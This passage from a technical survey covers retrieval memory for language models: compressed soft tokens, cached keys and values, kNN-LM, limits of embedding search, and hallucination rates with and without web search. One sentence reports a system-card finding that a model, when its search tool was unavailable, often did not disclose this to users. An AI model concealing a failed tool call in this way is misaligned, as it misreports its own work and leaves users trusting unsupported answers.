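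Guo and colleagues compared several compression methods using Mistral-7B and five retrieved documents on five question-answering datasets. They counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. Full text averaged 64.56 and xRAG 42.90. But Cheng and colleagues had designed and tested xRAG with a single document, and left multiple documents to future work. Having few vectors can't fully explain xRAG's low score, since DEX-Comp reached 63.09 at the same 128-fold compression. With 16 tokens per vector, DEX-Comp scored 68.38, almost four points more than full text. When another language model judged the answers, its lead was two points.

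It would be surprising if a compressed document were better evidence than the document itself. The comparison isn't quite fair, because DEX-Comp had trained on questions from these five datasets and the full-text Mistral had not. Guo and colleagues also gave the full-text model matching reinforcement learning. The accuracies below are those of the judging model:

| Mistral-7B with five documents | Accuracy (%) | Training (GPU-hours) |
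|---|---|---|
| Full text, no extra training | 70.53 | none |
| Vectors, distillation only | 67.92 | 1.5 |
| Vectors, distillation and reinforcement learning (DEX-Comp) | 72.54 | 13 |
| Full text, reinforcement learning | 76.78 | 38 |

The trained full-text model beats DEX-Comp by more than four points, and by more than seven on HotpotQA. DEX-Comp's lead over untrained full text therefore comes from the training, and compression still loses accuracy. However, compression cuts the GPU time for training to about a third. With 30 documents, full-text training no longer fit into the memory of the eight GPUs that Guo and colleagues had, whereas DEX-Comp could still train and reached 72.0%, against 69.5% for untrained full text.

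Lin and colleagues compared REFRAG with a LLaMA-2-7B that they had fine-tuned on the same question-answering data. With ten passages each, the two had about the same average score over 16 tasks. At equal input length, which allowed REFRAG eight passages and LLaMA one, REFRAG's average was 1.22 points higher. Results varied widely by task. REFRAG gained 4.6 points on FEVER, a fact-checking test, but lost one point on Natural Questions, and its score on BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set, fell from 29.2 to 3.3.

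Compression helps most clearly when the text would not otherwise fit. LLaMA-2-7B has a context window of about 4,000 tokens, so in long conversations with ten retrieved passages per turn, the full-text model lost part of the conversation. The full-text model scored 16.5 on one conversational dataset, and REFRAG scored 21.2.

### Giving some entries more space

Fixed compression gives a useless chunk as much space as the one that holds the answer. REFRAG can therefore put selected chunks back into the input as ordinary text. A small network looks at the chunk vectors and picks the chunks to expand, and reinforcement learning rewards it when the main model then predicts the following text better. If the system expands a fraction p of the chunks, the overall compression is

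$$\frac{c}{1 - p + cp}$$

In the example with 80 chunks of 16 tokens, expanding five leaves 75 vectors and adds 80 ordinary tokens, for a total of 155 positions, or about 8-fold compression. Lin and colleagues found that the model predicted text better with this mixture than with everything compressed 8-fold. People can also read the expanded chunks, which the network selected as most important, but not the rest.

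Feng and colleagues vary the number of vectors instead. ElasticMem is a memory for agents, and its entries are pieces of past conversations or cards that describe how to do a task. For each entry, it stores a search key and the vectors that the language model computed for the entry's last 20 tokens. These vectors can contain information about the whole entry, because each token's vector depends on all the tokens before it.

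To search, the answering model generates one extra token, and the system uses the model's internal state at that point as the query. A small network then compares the top entries and assigns each a budget of 0 to 20 vectors. An entry with a budget of b contributes its last b vectors, projected into soft tokens. Reinforcement learning trains the query, the budgets and the use of the vectors together, rewarding correct answers.

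In one example from Feng and colleagues, a user asks how meditation helped with studying. The search ranks several memories about group projects and peer study highly, but these get small budgets, while lower-ranked memories linking meditation with stress, or anxiety with poor concentration, get larger ones. An entry with a budget of 0 is listed as retrieved but never reaches the model, so a log of retrieved entries alone would mislead an auditor here.

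ElasticMem outperformed trained text memory, a different result from DEX-Comp's. On LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations, a Qwen2.5-7B model that read its memories as text answered 65.0% of questions correctly after the same type of reinforcement learning, and 68.2% with more trainable weights. ElasticMem answered 84.1% correctly. Part of the gain may come from finding better entries, because ElasticMem also trains the search. Feng and colleagues state that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the budgets. ElasticMem depends on task-specific training. A version trained on a different conversational dataset scored 72.6% on LoCoMo, and one trained on household tasks in a simulated home scored 62.1%.

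### Attention over cached keys and values

Soft tokens still take up positions in the input, and attention over cached keys and values avoids this. In the design of Wu, Rabe and colleagues, the layer that searches the cache computes one result from the current text, V_c, and another from the 32 retrieved pairs, V_m, and blends them:

$$V = g\,V_m + (1 - g)\,V_c, \qquad g = \sigma(b)$$

The function σ turns the learned number b into a value between 0 and 1. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel, and each head has its own b, which is the same for every token. During training, most heads came to rely almost entirely on the memory.

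Adding a searchable cache can lower a model's perplexity more than enlarging its context window. On computer code, a model with a 512-token window had a perplexity of 3.05. Enlarging the window to 2,048 tokens reduced this to 2.22, while keeping the 512-token window and adding a cache of 8,192 tokens reduced it to 2.09. That cache lengthened each training step from 0.2 to 0.25 seconds, and a cache of 65,000 tokens lengthened it to 0.6 seconds.

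Klett and Ahle (2024), in *Extended Mind Transformers*, showed that existing models can use such a cache without any further training. They dropped the gate and put the retrieved keys and values (K_M and V_M) next to those of the current text (K_L and V_L) in a single attention step:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,(K_M \oplus K_L)^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)(V_M \oplus V_L)$$

The retrieved pairs come from far outside the current text, so their position information needs adjusting. For Llama 2, giving them no position worked best. The model also had to search the cache in most layers. When only the last third or half of the layers did so, it answered fewer than ten questions correctly out of sets of 164 to 224.

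To make sure answers came from the cache and not the weights, Klett and Ahle altered the facts in Wikipedia articles. For example, they changed the songwriter of "These Boots Were Made For Walking" from Lee Hazlewood to Terry Allen and counted "Terry Allen" as correct. With documents of about 2,000 tokens, Llama-2-7B did better with the whole document in its input (42.7%) than with the cache (38.6%). With documents of about 16,000 tokens, it did better with the cache (33.5% against 17.7%).

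The cache also works alongside ordinary retrieval. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 that received the five best-matching chunks as text scored between 44.5% and 50.2%, depending on document length. When it could also search a cache of the whole document, it scored between 50.0% and 59.3%.

These caches are too large for a bank the size of Wikipedia. Cheng and colleagues cite 1.05 MB per token for storing a model's activations. At that rate, a 256-token passage takes 269 MB, and 21 million passages would take 5.6 million GB. Wu, Rabe and colleagues saved only one layer, which needs much less storage, but they still used the cache for one document at a time and cleared it before the next.

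Logging is also harder. A system that pastes in text selects entries once per question, while the model of Wu, Rabe and colleagues retrieves 32 pairs for every token in each of 8 attention heads, or 25,600 pairs over a 100-token answer. Klett and Ahle condense such lists by reporting the stored tokens that the layers retrieved most often.

### Mixing at the output

The datastore of kNN-LM, the system of Khandelwal and colleagues, has one entry for every token of a text collection. The key k_i is the vector that the language model computed for the words before that token, and the value v_i is the token itself. While predicting the next token after a context x, the system computes the vector f(x), finds the nearest keys N, and turns their distances d into probabilities:

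$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) \propto \sum_{i \in N} \mathbf{1}[y = v_i]\, e^{-d(k_i, f(x))}$$

The symbol **1**[y = v_i] is 1 if the stored token is y and 0 otherwise, so each neighbour votes for the token that followed it. The system then mixes this with the model's own prediction, using a fixed weight λ:

$$p(y \mid x) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)$$

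Suppose the text so far is "The company moved its head office to", and the search finds three neighbours. Two, at distances 1 and 2, continued with "Paris", and the third, at distance 2, continued with "Lyon". Then p_kNN is 0.79 for "Paris" and 0.21 for "Lyon". If the model alone gives "Paris" a probability of 0.2 and λ is 0.25, the final probability is 0.25 × 0.79 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35.

Khandelwal and colleagues retrieved 1,024 neighbours for each token. On WikiText-103, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, a λ of 0.25 worked best and reduced perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though the datastore held only the model's own training text. Retrieval helped most with rare patterns such as names and facts. A higher λ of 0.65 suited a change of subject matter. A model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books, and adding a datastore of books reduced this to 20.47, compared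 with 11.89 for a model trained on books. Better next-word prediction doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning.

With the mixing formula, an auditor can calculate how much each entry contributed to a prediction. In the example, the nearest neighbour supplies 0.14 of the 0.35 probability of "Paris". The other designs in this section don't allow such a direct calculation, because they pass the retrieved material through further layers, which combine it with everything else. But the calculation covers only one token at a time, with up to 1,024 neighbours per token, and it can't explain the 0.15 that comes from the model's weights.

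## What does similarity search fail to find?

A similarity search returns the entries whose embeddings are closest to the query's, but an entry can be close without being useful. Suppose someone asks an assistant to book a restaurant for dinner with Sam, and the memory bank holds a dozen notes about past restaurant bookings and one note that Sam is allergic to shellfish. The booking notes fill the top places because they resemble the request more, although the allergy matters most. A more exact search wouldn't help, because the booking notes are the nearest entries.

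Encoders learn what counts as close from their training pairs, so they can miss kinds of relevance absent from those pairs. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) finds that off-the-shelf retrievers have blind spots for particular entities, and that a small added model can predict them. Other misses come from the geometry of the embeddings.

### Sets that no query can return

The four entries in the earlier worked example, A = (1, 0), B = (0.6, 0.8), C = (0, 1) and D = (-1, 0), lie on a circle in that order. A query gives the highest scores to the entries nearest to it on the circle, so with k = 2 it always returns two neighbours: A and B, B and C, C and D, or D and A. No query returns A and C together, because B lies between them on one side and D on the other, and no query returns B and D together for the same reason. If a question needs both A and C, the system has to raise k to 3 and accept B or D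 as well.

Moving the entries around the circle doesn't help, since four points on a circle have only four neighbouring pairs. With 46 entries, queries could return only 46 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

With more embedding dimensions, queries can retrieve more of the possible sets of entries, but never every set in a large bank. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) cites a consequence of Radon's theorem in geometry. If a bank has more than d + 1 entries, where d is the number of dimensions, there is always some group of entries that no query can rank above all the others.

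### How many dimensions does a bank need?

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, calculated how many dimensions a bank of n entries needs if every set of k entries must be reachable. They require a safety gap, so that the worst-scoring entry in the set still beats the best-scoring entry outside it by at least 2γ. All vectors have length 1. The argument has four steps:

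1. Each set S needs a query u_S that returns it.
2. Any two different sets S and T differ in at least one entry each way. The query for S must score its own entry at least 2γ higher than T's, and the query for T must do the reverse. This is only possible if the two queries are at least 2γ apart.
3. Balls of radius γ around the queries therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ.
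4. The volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius, so at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d of the small balls fit inside the large one.

The number of sets can't exceed the number of balls, which gives

$$\binom{n}{k} \le \left(1 + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^d, \qquad d \ge \frac{\log \binom{n}{k}}{\log(1 + 1/\gamma)}$$

With a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly standard, a bank of 10 million entries needs at least 14 dimensions for k = 2, 61 for k = 10 and 521 for k = 100. Common embeddings have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, so they meet this bound at the usual values of k. However, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) prove in *$\mathbb{R}^{2k}$ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-$k$ Retrieval* that in a large bank the gap can't exceed about 1/√k, which is 0.1 for k = 100. So no number of dimensions would give every set of 100 entries a gap of 0.2.

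The bound is only a minimum, so Weller and colleagues also tested what an optimizer can achieve. They left out the text and let the optimizer adjust the query and entry vectors directly until every pair of entries had a query that retrieved it. With 45 dimensions, this worked up to about 626 entries. By extrapolating the curve, they estimate a limit of 1.7 million entries for 768 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096.

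### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues then built LIMIT, a dataset of 50,000 short descriptions of invented people, each listing things the person likes, such as Hawaiian pizza or sports cars. Each of its 1,000 very simple questions asks who likes one thing, and exactly two people do. All the answers come from the same 46 people, who form 1,035 pairs, just enough to give each question a different pair, so the questions cover nearly every pair in the group.

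The table shows recall@2 and recall@100, which here mean the share of the right entries that appear in the top 2 and the top 100.

| Method | Numbers per vector | Recall@2 (%) | Recall@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Promptriever | 4,096 | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (one vector per token) | | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | | 85.7 | 93.6 |

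Even when Weller and colleagues cut the dataset to descriptions of 46 people, the best single-vector model put only 54.3% of the right descriptions in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 questions together, answered every question correctly. BM25 does well because the questions repeat the exact words of the descriptions. When Weller and colleagues replaced words in this smaller dataset with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%.

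### Is the dimension really to blame?

Several replies accept the mathematics but dispute that it explains the LIMIT scores. *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to make every set of k entries reachable, whatever the size of the bank, so five are enough for LIMIT, where k = 2. But this result doesn't require any safety gap. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the gap this result guarantees. For k = 2 and 50,000 entries, the gap is about 10⁻²⁰, far too small for ordinary computer arithmetic.

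Bangachev and colleagues also found that getting close to the largest possible gap requires a number of dimensions proportional to k log(n/k), and that this many is enough. For k = 10, a bank that grows from a million to a billion entries needs only about 60% more dimensions. This helps explain why 768 numbers per passage can work for all of Wikipedia. They also found that a different training objective solved the free-vector task with far fewer dimensions, so the limits that Weller and colleagues measured partly reflect their training method.

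Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*. Using banks with fixed embeddings, they calculated a query vector for each question that ranks the right entries as high as possible. On nearly all of 20 datasets, these vectors reached a recall above 95%, even with a small encoder from 2019. Query vectors from real encoders rarely exceeded 50% and were often below 25%. The 95% is an optimistic upper bound because the calculation used the list of right answers, but it shows that suitable query vectors exist and that the encoders fail to produce them.

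After fine-tuning on part of LIMIT's questions, Qwen3-Embedding-4B answered those perfectly but reached only 6.8% recall on the rest, although it had seen every right entry in training. A model with one vector per token reached 99.8%. BRIGHT is a set of hard questions that often share few words with the right documents. Qwen3's recall there was 98.2% on the training questions and 24.5% on new ones. Wikum and colleagues caution that a different training setup might do better.

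There is also a theoretical reason why learning could be hard. In one artificial task, changing one word of a query completely changes which entries are correct, as if "waterproof insulated jacket" and "lightweight waterproof jacket" should return entirely different results. A small network could encode these queries perfectly, but a learner that uses only averages over the training data, roughly as common training methods do, would need exponentially many averages to beat chance. But real searches may not resemble this task, and a learner that can use individual examples solves it easily.

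### Questions that need two linked facts

A user might ask, "What is the phone number of Anna's landlord?" when one entry says that Anna rents her flat from Marek Nowak and another gives Marek Nowak's number. The first entry resembles the question, but the second mentions neither Anna nor a landlord, so an entry about Anna's own new phone number will probably rank above it. The two facts are linked by the name Marek Nowak, which isn't in the question.

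A larger k is an unreliable fix, because the second entry could rank 12th or 12,000th. Better embeddings don't fully solve the problem either, because the encoder would have to place the question near Marek's number without knowing that Marek is the landlord, a fact stored in the bank. Questions like this are called multi-hop.

*Beyond the Final Embedding* (Luo, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a language model answered correctly from ten retrieved memories on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations. Averaged over eight embedding models, the language model answered 74.0% of single-hop questions and 51.6% of multi-hop questions correctly. Search accounts for only part of the difference, because multi-hop questions also require the model to combine facts.

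### ArcMemo and abstract puzzles

Similarity search also has trouble with entries that hold general ideas. *ArcMemo* (Ho, Si and colleagues, 2025) built a memory bank for ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one into the other. The bank holds concepts drawn from the solutions to 160 earlier puzzles, and each concept is written as a situation and a suggestion for handling it.

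In an early test by Ho and colleagues, one model described each new puzzle in words, and the system retrieved the concepts whose embeddings best matched the description. The solver, o3-mini, scored 0.22 with this retrieval and 0.26 without memory. Ho and colleagues found that most of the retrieved concepts were irrelevant to the puzzle, that the matches followed the wording too closely, and that a few vague concepts came up far too often. They don't report how many puzzles the test used, and scores on this benchmark vary a lot between runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

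They then replaced the embedding search with a reasoning model. It looks for concepts whose notes fit the puzzle, tries to fill in their details, and uses the results to decide which other concepts to consider. They also rewrote the concepts to resemble small program functions, with inputs and outputs. With o4-mini as the solver and two attempts per puzzle, the score rose from 55.2 without memory to 59.3. Giving the solver all the concepts without selection did not improve on the score without memory.

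The two tests used different solvers, so their scores aren't directly comparable. The gain was only about four puzzles out of 100, and about two when the solver could retry twice. The method needs an extra call to a reasoning model for every puzzle and, like a reranker, suits only a small set of entries.

### Matching individual tokens

Token-level matching, which the model ColBERT made popular, keeps one vector for every token instead of one for the whole entry. For each query token q it finds the most similar token p in the entry, and it averages these best matches over the L tokens of the query:

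$$S(Q, P) = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{q \in Q} \max_{p \in P}\; q \cdot p$$

Multiple vectors can express rankings that a single vector can't. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) proves this for queries that combine several conditions, each with alternatives, such as "red or blue, and cotton or linen". For some banks, a single vector's length must grow exponentially with the number of conditions, while a multi-vector representation grows much more slowly. The vectors in the proof are far too large to use, so the paper also introduces ANDOR, a shopping benchmark with 50,000 products. Multi-vector models scored 2 to 10 times as high as single-vector models on it, and about twice as high after fine-tuning. *NeoMME* (2026) cautions that such proofs and synthetic tests don't show that token-level matching works better on every task.

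Luo and colleagues apply the idea without training a new model, because an ordinary encoder already computes a vector for each token before it produces the single embedding. Each query token retrieves the 64 most similar tokens from the whole bank, and the system scores the entries that contain them. It weights this score and the ordinary embedding score equally. With Qwen3-Embedding-4B, average recall@10 over eight benchmarks rose from 62.5% to 73.8%, and to 75.7% with a small trained add-on for the query. Stronger encoders gained less, with one 3-billion-parameter encoder rising from 77.9% to 79.6%.

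Better retrieval also improved the answers. On LoCoMo, average accuracy across the eight encoders rose from 74.0% to 84.0% for single-hop questions and from 51.6% to 59.7% for multi-hop questions, so the gap between them remained.

The main drawback of storing a vector for each token is the space it takes. For one LoCoMo bank of 568 entries, it increased the index of a smaller Qwen3 encoder from 2.2 MB to 154 MB and the time per query from 17 to 29 milliseconds. Storing each number in four bits reduced these to 26 MB and 22 milliseconds with almost no loss of recall. Without this compression, the token vectors alone would take 5.6 TB for 21 million Wikipedia passages of about 130 tokens each.

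### Adding word-based search

Hybrid search, which adds BM25 scores to the embedding scores, needs much less storage and compute than token matching. Luo and colleagues put the two scores on the same scale and weighted them equally. With Qwen3-Embedding-4B, average recall@10 rose from 62.5% to 69.7%, about two-thirds of the gain from untrained token matching. On the LoCoMo bank, the BM25 index took 0.23 MB and a query took less than a millisecond.

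Hybrid search helps most when the question and the entry share a rare word or name. It doesn't help with the allergy note or the landlord's number, where the useful entry and the question share hardly any words. On REALTALK, a set of real conversations, adding BM25 to the smaller Qwen3 encoder left recall unchanged.

### Searching more than once

A model can find linked facts by searching again after it reads the first results. In the landlord example, it finds the entry with Marek Nowak's name, then searches for "Marek Nowak phone number" and retrieves the entry that the first search missed. The 2014 *Memory Networks* system did this to locate the milk. A model can also use its general knowledge to search for something the user never mentioned, such as whether Sam has any food allergies.

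The searches are fast, but each round adds a call to the language model, which has to read the results and write the next query. The input also grows. Three rounds that each return ten 256-token passages add 7,680 tokens, unless the system discards some along the way. Errors build up too, because a wrong name from the first round makes the second search look for the wrong person. If each search finds its fact 80% of the time, a chain of two succeeds 64% of the time and a chain of three 51%.

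## Does retrieved memory make factual answers more accurate?

A fair test of retrieval compares the same model's answers to the same questions under three conditions: closed-book, with only its parametric memory; with the passages that a real search returns; and with the right passage, supplied by the researchers. The difference in accuracy between the first two conditions shows what the memory bank adds, and the difference between the last two shows what the search loses. Many studies leave out one condition, so readers can't tell whether a weak result comes from the search or from the model's reading.

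If the search finds the evidence for a share r of the questions, and the model is right with probability a when it has the evidence and b when it doesn't, then

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a + (1 - r)\,b$$

Suppose the search finds the evidence 80% of the time, and the model is right 90% of the time with it and 30% without it. Accuracy is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. But a failed search still returns k passages, all irrelevant. If those passages lower the model's accuracy after a failed search from 30% to 10%, overall accuracy is 0.74.

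Retrieval can make a model less accurate if it already knows most of the answers. Suppose a model scores 85% without retrieval, 95% with the right passage and 40% with irrelevant ones. If the search finds the right passage 80% of the time, the model's score with retrieval is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.84, or 84%.

### Error rates with and without search

In 2020, Lewis and colleagues' retrieval system answered 44.5% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 34.5% for a closed-book model many times its size, with 11 billion parameters. EMAT later scored almost as high as the retrieval system with an even smaller model than theirs.

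Recent models gain far more on SimpleQA, a set of hard questions with short, undisputed answers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5 with thinking answers 55% of them correctly without web access, one point more than its predecessor o3. With web search it reaches 95.1%, as Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard*. About 3% of the benchmark's questions contain errors, so there is hardly anything left to gain. (Web search is top-k retrieval with the web as the memory bank, although the model usually decides when to search and can search several times.)

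OpenAI also measures the hallucination rate of longer answers, the share of factual claims that contain an error. One test asks for biographies of notable people, and another model checks each claim online. The charts *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* show that browsing cut GPT-5's rate on this test from 3.7% to 1.0%, and o3's from 24.2% to 5.7%. When the prompts asked about broad concepts, GPT-5's rate fell only from 1.1% to 0.7%, because it made few errors to begin with.

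OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports fewer factual errors for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it doesn't separate answers with browsing from answers without, so the contribution of search is unknown. OpenAI also gave the models tasks that need a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted the answers that didn't disclose this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra. Disclosing a failed search doesn't raise accuracy, but it spares the user a wrong answer.

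Fan and colleagues ran a much harder test, with 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. Another model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the tested model had to cite a source for every factual claim. An automated judge looked up the sources, reading the full text where needed, and marked a claim as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For coding, the judge looked for invented packages and functions, and scored each answer as a whole. The table shows the hallucination rates in percent.

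| Topic | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search | GPT-5.2 thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 thinking, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research papers | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search greatly reduced hallucination rates in research and medicine, but it didn't reduce them for GPT-5.2 in law or Opus 4.5 in coding. The rates partly reflect citation quality, because a true claim with the wrong source counts as a hallucination. Newer models have since replaced both GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5.

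### How much the search loses

*CORTEX* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight leading models under all three conditions, with real retrieval tested using both a single search and repeated searches. Its 917 questions are in Chinese, and each draws on two documents. For every question, the model searched a pool of 6,000 candidates. The table shows percent accuracy on the questions in which one document leads to the other.

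| Model | Closed-book | One search | Repeated searches | Right documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.6 | 26.9 | 33.8 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.1 | 65.7 | 52.5 | 82.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35.3 | 50.9 | 62.5 | 91.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.2 | 58.4 | 60.9 | 96.1 |
| Average of all eight | 33.0 | 47.2 | 54.8 | 87.1 |

The formula gives a rough estimate of r, the share of searches that succeeded. If failed searches did GPT-5.4 no harm, then 60.9 = r × 96.1 + (1 − r) × 47.2, so r is about 0.28. If they did harm, r must be higher. Either way, most of the shortfall comes from the search rather than reading. But a language model wrote the questions from pairs of documents in different subject areas, which makes the search unusually hard.

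Search within a single document works better. In *VELD-QA* (2026), which tests models on long documents whose evidence is partly visual, the top three search results included all the necessary pages for 886 of the 1,039 questions that didn't involve charts (85%). Strong models were less accurate with retrieved pages than with hand-picked ones only on the other 153 questions. Gemini lost accuracy even when the search had returned every necessary page, probably because the extra pages distracted it.

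Giving the model the whole document instead of searching it raised accuracy for only three of nine models (GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5), by 2.8 to 4.3 points. It lowered accuracy for five others by 3.4 to 13.3 points. The best results with all pages were still 2.3 to 4.8 points below those with hand-picked pages.

### Questions about an invented world

Tests on real facts can miss a failed search, because the model may know the answer from training. Klett and Ahle avoided this problem by altering facts in Wikipedia articles. Another way is to ask about an invented world. The model then knows almost nothing about the subject, so b is close to zero, accuracy is roughly r × a, and nearly every correct answer must come from the bank.

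In *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) tested Qwen3-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, on 585 questions about Aventuria, the setting of the German tabletop role-playing game *The Dark Eye*. They mainly wanted to know which language a model should reason in when its documents are German, but they also tested it without retrieval. The memory bank held three sourcebooks, about 1.13 million tokens, split into roughly 2,250 chunks. The model could search the bank repeatedly and received three chunks each time. A larger model from the same family rated each answer from 1 to 5, using the reference answer and the source passage.

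| Setup | Average rating | Answers rated 1 | Answers rated 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, no retrieval | 1.335 | 478 | 13 |
| Qwen3-235B, no retrieval | 1.323 | 490 | 12 |
| Qwen3-30B, weakest retrieval setup | 3.409 | 115 | 201 |
| Qwen3-30B, best retrieval setup | 3.903 | 80 | 323 |

Without retrieval, both models scored near the minimum, and the larger one did no better despite having almost eight times as many parameters. When they answered wrongly, the smaller model invented names, while the larger one gave names that exist elsewhere in Aventuria, so it must have picked up some of the game's vocabulary in training. The few correct answers without retrieval concerned facts that also hold in the real world, for example that mangroves take hold with stilt roots. Hauck and colleagues didn't run the larger model with retrieval, so the study doesn't show whether size helps once the model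 has the passages.

The automated ratings are imprecise. One of the researchers rated 50 answers by hand and agreed exactly with the automated judge on 66% and within one point on 90%. In four of the five larger disagreements, the judge gave a 1 to an answer that the human rated 3 or 4. Such errors could obscure the small differences between retrieval setups, but they can't explain a gap of more than two points. Three experts on the game also rated answers to 30 multi-hop questions. Their average ratings were 1.19 without retrieval and between 2.78 and 3.01 with it.

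An invented world also lets researchers ask models about things that certainly don't exist. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) did this with 32,000 to 200,000 tokens of documents in the input. GLM-4.6 made up an answer to 10.2% of such questions with a shorter input and to 78.6% with a longer one. Supplying documents therefore doesn't stop a model from inventing answers.

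### Legal research tools

Some companies have marketed retrieval-based legal research tools as free of hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a preregistered study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested this claim on products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less than GPT-4 did as a general-purpose chatbot. TaxProf Blog reports that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research 42%, and that Thomson Reuters said its own tests showed lower hallucination rates for Westlaw.

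These figures describe products from 2024. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the tested versions appear to be old, and LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* calls the study outdated as evidence about current tools.

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), a later Stanford study, tested two other features of these products on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the US states. One was whether a state lets unemployed people keep their benefits while they start a business. The answer key came from tables that US Department of Labor attorneys compile. In the results below, precision is the share of "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of true "yes" cases that the system found.

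| System | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "yes" | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Best ordinary RAG system from earlier work | 66 | 57 | 81 |
| Westlaw AI | 58 | 50 | 91 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64 | 69 | 29 |
| STARA | 83 | 76 | 87 |

Westlaw AI answered "yes" far too often, and Lexis+ AI missed most of the relevant laws. Westlaw AI accepts only 300 characters per query, so Afane and colleagues had to cut most of the explanation from each question. For 24 questions, they also asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all fifty, and 12 of its answers changed.

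STARA comes from the same research group, which is reason for some caution. It has a language model check every provision that passes a keyword filter, instead of using top-k retrieval. This takes about 3.3 hours for one question across fifty states, or 50 minutes with four parallel jobs. Checking every match suits a question that needs evidence from every state, whereas a small fixed k would leave some states out.

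Afane and colleagues checked 181 "yes" answers from STARA that were counted as wrong under the answer key and found that 135 were right, because the attorneys had missed the provisions. Correcting these errors raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers didn't correct the commercial tools' scores, but in a sample of three questions, only 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 disputed "yes" answers and 3 of Lexis+ AI's 8 were right. This study and the first tested different features on different tasks, so comparing their scores can't show whether the products have improved.

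In another field test, experienced public defenders put 100 queries to NotebookLM, Google's tool for answering questions from a user's own documents. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) reports problems in 66% of the answers. The problems included invented citations, missed legal nuance and long-winded text, so the figure isn't a factual error rate.

### Which facts gain most

The gain from retrieval depends heavily on what the model already holds in its weights. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) separates two causes of closed-book errors: training never properly covered the fact, or the model saw it but stored it too imprecisely. Picking one of K equally likely answers takes log₂ K bits. If a model has B bits of usable memory for M unrelated facts, it must get some of them wrong once

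$$\frac{B}{M} < \log_2 K$$

Storing a birthday takes about 8.5 bits, because it has 366 possible values and can't be worked out from other facts. Facts that follow a pattern take less space. With a memory bank, the model's parameters no longer limit how many facts it can store, and the search becomes the bottleneck.

Retrieval therefore helps most with rare, recent and private facts. A company's internal manuals, much like Aventuria, weren't in the model's training data, so a larger model won't know them either. With rare facts, the model may know just enough to guess. Fan and colleagues found that models often declined to answer questions about artworks and papers that don't exist, but tended to make up answers about real, little-known ones.

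Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026), in *ListQA*, measured how much closed-book models miss on questions that ask for a whole list, such as an artist's award nominations between two dates. Their score combines how many of the right items the model lists with how many of its listed items are right. All the models did better on timeless questions than on questions tied to a period. The researchers then gave some of the models the Wikipedia page that contained the answer:

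| Model | Closed-book score | Score with the right page | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 | 50.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 75.8 | 48.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 | 64.5 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 3.3 | 37.6 | 34.3 |

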